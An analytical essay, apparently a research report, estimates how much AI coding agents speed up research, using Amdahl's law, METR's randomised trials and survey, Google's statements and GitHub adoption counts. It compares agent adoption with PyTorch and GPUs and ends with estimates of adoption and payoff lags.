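A GPU could save more time on the first large training run than it took to learn to use. Nobody seems to have measured how much automatic differentiation or PyTorch sped up research, and the effect may have been too small to notice in the number of papers published. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI assistants than without them, but by early 2026 AI was probably saving them time. Even so, Google reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its AI research as a whole.

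### Speeding up part of a project

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on programming. If a tool makes programming three times faster, the 40 days shrink to about 13 and the project takes about 73. The researcher is then about 1.36 times as fast overall. In general, if a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the work the tool doesn't affect, and p/s is the time the affected work now takes. This is Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speedup for a few values.

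| Share of the work affected (p) | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Even if a tool did all the programming instantly, the remaining work would still take 60 of the 100 days, so the project could be at most 1.67 times as fast. Each further improvement also brings a smaller gain. Once programming is three times faster, it takes up only 18% of the shortened project, and tripling its speed again raises the overall speedup from 1.36 to 1.55.

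### GPUs and frameworks

With GPUs, p is roughly the share of a project that researchers spend waiting for training. Rob Fergus estimated that GPUs were 50 times faster, which means training AlexNet on CPUs would have taken about 275 days instead of five and a half. If the rest of the project took 60 days, training would have been 82% of the total, and GPUs would have cut the project from 335 days to about 66, a speedup of 5.1. But for a researcher who spent only 5% of the time waiting for small networks to train, GPUs would have given a speedup of 1.05.

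Learning a new tool also takes time. If learning CUDA took three months, someone training a network the size of AlexNet would have recovered that time on the first run, but a researcher who spent ten days a year waiting for training would have needed more than nine years.

The formula overstates how much time GPUs saved because it leaves out the work researchers can do while a network trains, like writing a paper or starting another project. Researchers also used much of the extra speed to train larger networks instead of finishing sooner, which produced better results, such as the falling error on ImageNet after 2012.

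Frameworks saved programming time. Nobody recorded how much of a project went on gradients, but if deriving and programming them took 20% of the time and Theano made this ten times faster, the whole project would go 1.22 times as fast. PyTorch made less difference, because its users already had automatic gradients. If debugging network code took 25% of the time and PyTorch halved that, projects would go 1.14 times as fast, and a researcher who spent two weeks learning PyTorch would break even 16 weeks after starting to learn it.

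A 14% gain per person would have been hard to see in the number of papers because the field was growing so fast. OpenAI reported a much larger gain from PyTorch, but only for one part of the work.

### What assistants speed up

Programming may take up less of a developer's day than people assume. Dubach, a blogger who collects evidence on AI and productivity, cites monitoring data from 250,000 developers in which the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI sped up only coding, it could make a developer at most 1.12 times as fast. But monitoring software may not count time spent reading code or thinking about a bug, and researchers also use assistants for data analysis and literature searches, so the share of their work that AI can speed up is probably well above 11%. That share is rarely measured.

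Large gains on single tasks are easier to find. Google completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If such migrations took 5% of engineers' time, completing them six times faster would make the engineers only about 4% faster overall.

A tool can also slow down the work it doesn't do. Suppose that 20 of the 60 other days in the 100-day project go to checking results and reviewing code. If AI produces more code to check and this work takes 50% longer, the project lasts 83 days instead of 73, and the speedup falls from 1.36 to 1.2. If this work took 2.3 times as long, the gain would disappear. Google Cloud (2025) reported a similar pattern from its annual survey of software teams. Teams that could change one part of a system without disturbing the rest, and that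 got quick feedback, gained from AI. Teams with tightly connected systems and slow procedures saw little or no benefit. Adoption was nearly complete, with 90% of all respondents using AI at work, but the benefits were very uneven.

### The trial of early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on this question between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Because every developer did some tasks each way, differences in skill between them could not explain the result.

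Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). They had expected the tools to speed them up, Fortune reported, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

One plausible explanation is that developers who know a project well already write good code quickly, and lose time correcting an assistant that doesn't know it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which Dubach also cites, 66% of developers named answers that were almost right as their biggest frustration with AI. The trial was small, its confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and it provides little evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

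The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools have changed a great deal since June 2025. Claude Code had only just gone on general release when the trial ended. METR also estimates the longest programming task that an AI model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By February 2026 that had reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, after doubling roughly every 128 days since 2023. METR's test tasks are tidier than real work, so progress on real work may have been slower. Even so, a result from early 2025 doesn't show how fast people work with the agents of late 2026. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

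### Why the follow-up was hard to run

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code projects, and METR again randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
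| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include an effect of zero, and METR called the results an unreliable measure of AI's effect on these developers. The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

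Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is 17%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

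METR concluded that the measured speedup was probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, but developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence of a gain than it looks, because developers in the early-2025 trial thought AI was helping them while it was slowing them down.

The ten returning developers seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it in well under a year. By then they had both more practice and better tools, and the experiment can't separate the two effects, so the change isn't clear evidence that AI speeds up work soon after adoption. If most of the change came from the tools, someone who first tried an agent in 2026 might have gained from it within weeks.

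The problem will get worse as more people adopt AI, because measuring a payoff requires people who work without it, and they will become scarce and unusual. METR is considering three changes: running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The people most attached to AI would be even less willing to sign up under the last design. The study of Microsoft's rollout, which estimated a 24% gain in merged code changes, avoided the problem but lacked random assignment.

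### What technical workers reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. On average, they had used AI for programming for 19 months and agents for seven.

| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, early 2026 | 3 times |
| Value of work, early 2026 (three questions) | 1.4 to 2 times |
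| Value of work, March 2025, from memory | 1.3 times |
| Value of work, March 2027, forecast | 2.5 times |

METR asked about speed and value separately because AI can change which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does the other 36 hours of work as before. The same output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a 3.9-fold speedup. But without AI the researcher would never have built the website. If it adds little to the project, the research has hardly sped up, and may have lost four hours of work.

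The formula for overall speedup avoids this mistake only if p is the share of time the task took before the tool arrived. Someone who instead uses the tasks they do now, and the time those tasks would have taken without the tool, will get far too high an answer. For the same reason, METR considers value the better guide to whether AI speeds up AI research, though people find it harder to estimate.

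METR also doubts that the gains in value are as large as people said. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may be better calibrated, or they may give that one finding too much weight. METR then examined seven respondents who had put the gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It inspected public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Two others made claims that didn't fit what METR knew agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing a great deal of useful work, and METR had too little information to judge the other two.

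The sample leans towards people with strong views about AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a large gain, but answers varied widely and some people offered more than their whole salary.

Respondents remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, about what the developers in METR's trial believed they were getting at the time. The trial found that the developers were working at 0.84 times their normal speed. If respondents exaggerated by the same factor in 2026, the doubling they reported on the same question would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. This is a rough estimate, because there is no reason to expect the error to stay constant, and the trial measured speed while the survey asked about value.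 But it shows that a large reported gain is compatible with a modest real one.

METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys and also ask managers, who may judge an employee's output more soberly than the employee does.

### What AI companies say about their own progress

AI companies were among the earliest and heaviest users of coding agents, so any research speedup should appear there first. Google has published the most detailed figures, but its October and November 2026 statements support different conclusions.

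The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with its newest model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Decrypt reported that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

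Amdahl's law explains how AI could write three quarters of the code without speeding up research very much. The overall speedup depends on the fraction of research time that AI speeds up and how much faster that part becomes, and the share of code written by AI measures neither. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing code, and the time they save goes on explaining tasks to agents and checking the results, the share of AI-written code can rise from 25% to 75% with little effect on the speed of research. Research may also have to wait for computing power, which agents don't supply.

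In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in a company podcast that agents now controlled part of the lab's computing power and used it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model. He also said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was still some way off (interview summarised in Schock (2026), *Deepmind*). A few days later, the Financial Times published an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process ran without people.

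These statements conflict less than they seem to. In the podcast, Kavukcuoglu was probably talking about a process that runs by itself, and in the newspaper about AI that helps researchers. A moderate speedup would also be hard to see in an index of progress. If AI made the lab 20% faster for six months, its models would end up only about five weeks ahead of the old trend, and a large increase in computing power could have the same effect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year.

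The October report deserves more weight than the interviews, because it is based on measurements and Google had little to gain commercially from a modest answer. However, a company also has an interest in telling regulators that its AI is not yet speeding up AI research. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, which is weak evidence that research has sped up. The models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the releases may reflect a product decision as much as faster research.

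The Chinese news site Ifeng reports, in *Google Rumoured to Be Close to "Recursive Self-Improvement"* (2026), that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a noticeable speed-up in AI progress since the summer of 2026. In an essay calling for slower development, he attributed it partly to AI doing more of the work of building new AI. Ifeng gives no measurements behind the claim, and quotes critics who suspect that large laboratories want regulation that would hold back smaller rivals. The heads of several leading companies have since signed a joint statement, which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces in his newsletter. In it, they say that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".

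## How long a lag do the past cases suggest for AI research assistants?

Coding agents are spreading through public software projects about as fast as PyTorch spread through research conferences. If machine learning researchers adopt agents at the same rate, most will be using them regularly by sometime between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, one and a half to three years after Anthropic previewed Claude Code. The past cases help much less in estimating when agents will speed up research as a whole.

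Nobody seems to have published a forecast for AI research assistants that uses GPUs, automatic differentiation, PyTorch and cloud computing as a reference class (a set of past cases used to predict a new one), so nobody else appears to have tested this comparison.

### A curve for coding agents

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched roughly 128,000 GitHub projects three times for traces of coding agents. They found traces in 26.5 to 32.9% of the projects in early April 2026, up from 22.2 to 28.7% in February and 15.9 to 22.6% at the end of October.

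The formula used for PyTorch's slopes also applies here, again assuming a ceiling of 100%. On the low estimate, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users rose from ln(15.9/84.1) = −1.67 to ln(26.5/73.5) = −1.02 in 155 days, a slope of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, adoption would take about 4.4/1.5 = 2.9 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

| Counts used | Slope per year (low, high estimate) | Years from 10% to 90% | Half of projects reached |
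|---|---|---|---|
| October and February | 1.3, 1.0 | 3.3, 4.3 | January 2027 |
| February and April | 2.0, 1.7 | 2.2, 2.5 | September to October 2026 |
| October and April | 1.5, 1.2 | 2.9, 3.6 | November to December 2026 |

All of these climbs fall within PyTorch's range of 2.0 to 5.4 years at the five conferences. The date for half of projects is 18 to 23 months after the Claude Code preview, close to the 20 to 26 months PyTorch took to pass TensorFlow. That similarity is partly luck, because counting from the release of Aider in 2023 would add more than a year to the first figure.

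The end-of-October 2025 figures are a safer base than the 15 to 19% share that Robbes and colleagues reported in mid-October, because the team seems to have revised its calculation two weeks later. Measuring from the earlier range to April gives a slope of 1.5 to 1.6 a year and a climb of just under three years.

The curve has passed one small test. Fitted to only the October and February counts, it would have predicted 25 to 31% for early April, about two points below the actual figures. Adoption sped up, so a single logistic curve fits only roughly.

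The ceiling is a bigger assumption. The shares of papers using PyTorch and TensorFlow add up to 100% by definition, but some projects may never use an agent. With a ceiling of 60%, the low estimate would reach half of projects in April 2027 instead of December 2026, and with a ceiling of 45% it never would. Some projects on the list have probably become inactive since Robbes and colleagues drew it up in August 2025, and inactive projects can't adopt agents.

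### Checking the projection

The newest count, from Zarzycki's *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), covers 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars. On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of them had at least one of the two main instruction files for agents, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and 29.1% had agent instructions in some format.

The curves in the table put adoption at 40 to 55% of projects by that date. Zarzycki's figure of 29.1% is lower because many projects use agents without an instruction file. In April, the low estimate of total adoption was 2.2 times the share with visible files among older projects, and 1.5 times among recently created ones. Multiplying 29.1% by these ratios gives 43 to 63%, which agrees with the projection.

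The agreement is loose because popular projects use agents more. Among the 89 projects with the most stars, 59.6% had one of the two files, compared with 23.2% in the least popular group. Applying the same multipliers to the least popular group gives 35 to 50%. Even that group includes only projects with at least 1,000 stars, while Robbes and colleagues included projects with as few as ten. Half of all projects is therefore a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, but the true share could be nearer 40%.

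Counts also miss hidden use, which is an error in the other direction. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 commits that Claude Code had helped to make by October 2025. The most common method, which looks only for the tool's own account, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Robbes and colleagues combine several methods, so they miss much less, but any such count is a minimum.

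A project also counts as an adopter after a single trace of agent use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) instead measured the share of proposed code changes with detectable AI involvement, which it put at 17.2% for the second quarter of 2026. Agents will probably reach half of projects well before they write half of the code.

### From software projects to researchers

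Research code is usually new, and new projects adopt agents fastest. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the beginning or after years of development. Robbes and colleagues found agents in 72 to 76% of about 12,800 projects created after August 2025. If research projects follow the same pattern, the share using agents passed half about a year after the Claude Code preview.

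That is probably too optimistic. To be counted, a project needed 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within about seven months, and an agent makes both easier to reach. If projects with agents were 2.6 times as likely as other projects to meet both thresholds, a true share of 50% would appear as 72%. Many of the new projects were also tools for building or running agents, and the people who make such tools are the most likely to use agents themselves.

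Surveys of researchers avoid this problem but have others. The best one found that 20% of quantitative social scientists used coding agents more than once a week in March 2026. After the earlier adjustments for enthusiastic volunteers and hidden use, the estimate is between about 6% and 20%. The table shows when half of these researchers would be regular users if their adoption curve had one of the slopes measured on GitHub.

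| Regular users in March 2026 | Slope of 2.0 | Slope of 1.5 | Slope of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | November 2026 | February 2027 | July 2027 |
| 11% | March 2027 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 6% | July 2027 | January 2028 | December 2028 |

Machine learning researchers are probably ahead of these dates. Zarzycki compared projects that have instruction files with similar projects that don't. After adjusting for age and activity and excluding tools for agents, the odds of having a file were 1.54 times as high for projects about language models and other generative AI as for other projects. On a logistic curve where the log-odds rise by 1.5 a year, this is a lead of ln(1.54)/1.5 ≈ 0.29 years, or about three and a half months. The lead over social scientists is probably longer, since machine learning researchers write more code. Half of the technical workers in METR's survey used Claude Code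 regularly in early 2026, though few of those invited replied.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

People who expect agents to spread faster than any earlier research tool point first to how easy they are to start using. To use GPUs, researchers had to buy the hardware and spend months learning CUDA. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes free instructions that turn an ordinary coding agent into a research assistant for machine learning and mathematics. A user can install them "within minutes" on a laptop or a computing cluster. In the longest session the paper reports, the agent worked for over 20 hours, sending experiments to several machines without human help.

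The benefit also appears quickly. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport quotes a developer who guessed that a task that used to take a week now took two days. Most of the more than 300 developers Newport surveyed had moved from writing code to instructing agents. Newport calls the speed of this change "stunning", then raises doubts about what it means. A researcher can try an agent on one afternoon's task and decide whether to keep using it, whereas nobody could test a very large neural network that quickly in 2009.

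Agents can also do some of the work of adopting them. In Zarzycki's count, 15.8% of the instruction sets matched the output of an agent's automatic set-up command, and an AI helped create 17.7% of the sets. Unlike Caffe, an agent can write its own tutorial and convert a laboratory's old code. Converting old code kept Facebook's engineers busy for more than a year after PyTorch had become popular with researchers.

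Finally, the tools improve while people are still deciding whether to use them. A researcher who found agents useless in spring 2025 could find them useful a year later with the same skills, and the faster growth in early 2026 came after the models improved.

These arguments are strong for first use but weaker for regular use, because people can also easily drop a tool that is easy to try. At Microsoft, engineers who already had an assistant in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep using it. The developer's guess of two days instead of a week also deserves less trust, because people in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

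### Reasons to expect a longer lag

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Its central forecast, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They expect this even if AI keeps improving quickly.

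*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, early users learn to work with them, and then organisations, laws and norms adapt. Unreliable AI models slow the second stage, even when they are capable. Learning curves and safety concerns slow the third, and the need to agree on new ways of working slows the fourth. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more once they had rearranged their machines around many small motors.

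Majority use comes mostly in the third stage and the payoff mostly in the fourth. Fast uptake of agents in 2026 is therefore compatible with their argument, but a rise in research output soon afterwards would be evidence against it.

Narayanan's slides illustrate the difference between uptake and effect. About 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming it saved a quarter of those hours, the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875%. These figures cover all workers and every kind of generative AI, so they are a poor guide to programmers today.

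Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from medicine in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Most doctors in a survey used AI, but much of that was for jobs such as transcribing notes, and only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. They add that use of these models rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. This one product change removed most of the delay because users had been ignoring a menu, rather than being slow to learn a new way of working.

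Research adds obstacles of its own, starting with checking. In Zarzycki's study, where AI did much of the work, labelling became almost free, but the time needed to check the labels hardly changed. Language models split the instruction files into 341,852 statements and labelled them for about $196. At 30 seconds each, a person would have needed some 2,850 hours. Zarzycki labelled only 60 statements by hand to check the result, and agreed with the models on a statement's general subject just 43 to 50% of the time. The models agreed with one another much more closely, so comparing two models would not have revealed the problem.

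Redesigning the work takes longer still. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't shrink the other two. In research, the outer layers would be choosing a question worth answering and convincing other people that the answer is right. By Amdahl's law, the time these layers take limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. The weak point of the argument is the claim that better models alone won't shrink the outer layers. In 23% of the sampled ICLR 2027 papers, researchers already reported AI help with ideas, analysis or proofs, so AI can help with at least some of the deciding.

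Trust and rules also slow adoption. Almost half of the instruction sets that Zarzycki studied tell agents to verify their work before declaring it finished, and four in five have been edited since they were written, so supervising an agent takes ongoing work. Projects disagree about whether to credit the AI. Among those with rules for commit messages, about 7.5% forbid naming it and roughly half as many require naming it, while rules for proposing changes more often require people to disclose AI use. Researchers face similar uncertainty because conferences have different disclosure rules, and those with confidential medical or personal data may not be allowed to send it to an AI company.

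Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that faster work may not produce more knowledge. In competitive fields such as science, they expect productivity gains to feed an arms race. If every group writes papers twice as fast and conferences accept the same number, each group has to submit twice as many to keep its place. Counting submissions would then suggest a large benefit where there was none.

Hospitals can adopt AI widely without replacing radiologists. In Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman notes that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. However, machine learning researchers can change methods overnight without asking anyone, whereas hospital departments treat patients under medical regulation.

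### Would AI that improves itself change the answer?

Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks the two sides disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. On this view, past tools are a poor guide because none of them could build its own successor.

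Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most obstacles to using powerful AI lie outside the AI, such as regulations and organisations' habits, so AI could improve its own design without removing them. They concede that if self-improvement does happen, they are more likely to be wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, returns to many of Alexander's points with another year of evidence. It also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that doesn't show the essay is wrong.

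*Lab vs. Life* identifies a different assumption in the case for slow change, that companies can't develop very capable AI without putting it to work in the world. Narayanan makes this claim directly in his slides, where he says that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. The assumption looks weak for machine learning research. An AI laboratory can run code, test it and train on the results in its own data centres, with its own researchers as the first users, whereas a car company has to wait for rare events on real roads.

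The disagreement matters little for the date of majority use. Alexander wrote in 2025, so the window runs from about 2027 to 2035, and if adoption follows the curves above, most public projects will have adopted agents by about 2027 or soon after. The disagreement matters much more for how much laboratories gain, because if Alexander is right, a laboratory's gain could go from too small to measure to very large within a few years, which has no precedent among past tools.

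### Where the comparison breaks down

PyTorch did the same job as TensorFlow, so a researcher who switched still designed the network, wrote the program and read the results. An agent takes over part of that work. A paper either used PyTorch or didn't, but researchers can use agents to very different degrees, from fixing one plot a month to running experiments every night. Among older projects with agent files, 21% had agents involved in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 41% of new ones. Agents did almost all the work in some new projects. Most researchers could therefore start using agents about as quickly as they adopted PyTorch, but take years longer to rely on them.

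Earlier tools were also fairly stable. A PyTorch program from 2018 looks much like one from 2020, and someone who adopted it early learned skills that lasted. Agents went from completing a line to running a project overnight within months. The traces that researchers count to measure adoption have also changed. Between January and August 2025, 74% of new adopters in Zarzycki's sample started with a CLAUDE.md file, but from May 2026 only 17% did, as projects moved to AGENTS.md. An adoption share measured in early 2026 could therefore be a poor guide to how many people will use later tools, or what they will use them for.

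Money may limit how widely researchers adopt AI agents, as it did for cloud computing. PyTorch was free, but agents charge for use and also take up computing time. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested how well AI research agents schedule experiments on GPUs. The median run took 1.44 times as long as a careful schedule would have. In the worst example it highlights, an agent kept its GPUs 93% busy but took 19 hours to do four hours of work. On a rented server at $30 an hour, that would cost $570 instead of $120. Typical waste is probably smaller, because the tests used simulated GPUs and nine tasks chosen because agents wasted time on them, and the careful schedules relied on information the agents lacked. The comparison still suggests that a laboratory with a fixed budget can't get proportionally more results by adding agents.

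Agents are easy to try and improving rapidly, which should make them spread faster than PyTorch did, but their cost and the need to check their work should slow them down. The past cases are also biased towards fast adoption, because PyTorch succeeded and most new tools don't. That bias is smaller for agents in general, which are already used in a quarter or more of projects, than for any one product. Claude Code could fall out of use, as Theano did, even if agents become standard, as automatic differentiation did.

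### The estimates

The confidence in the last column is a judgement, since no formula can give a probability from four past cases.

| Delay | Measured from | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to demonstration, coding agents | Claude Code preview, February 2025 | About 1 year | Moderate |
| Time to majority use, any AI assistant, machine learning researchers | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Under 3 years, already reached | High |
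| Time to majority use, agents in public software projects | February 2025 | 1½ to 2½ years | About 80% |
| Time to majority use, regular use of agents by machine learning researchers | February 2025 | 1½ to 3 years | About 70% |
| Time to majority use, regular use of agents by quantitative social scientists | February 2025 | 2 to 4 years | About 60% |
| Time to payoff, one programmer | First regular use | Weeks to a year | Moderate |
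| Time to payoff, a laboratory's research as a whole | AI writing a quarter of new code | 2 years or more | Low |

The estimate of the time to demonstration is based mostly on the jump in adoption at the start of 2026, when better models seem to have convinced many programmers who had held back. The past cases are almost no help in estimating it, because only GPUs had a clear demonstration.

The estimates of majority use are the most reliable because they draw on both the slope of PyTorch's rise and several direct counts of agents. They would be wrong if researchers' use levelled off below half, perhaps because of cost or rules on data. They could also put majority use too late. Agent use is above average in new projects and among machine learning researchers, so a good survey might find that most machine learning researchers were using agents regularly before the end of 2026.

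The past cases provide little evidence of how long it takes for a new tool to speed up research after people adopt it, because nobody measured how much frameworks sped up research. Individual programmers were probably gaining from agents by early 2026, but Google, where AI wrote a quarter of new code in October 2024, still found no significant overall speed-up two years later. The lag at Google was therefore at least about two years, and neither the past cases nor the current data provide an upper limit.
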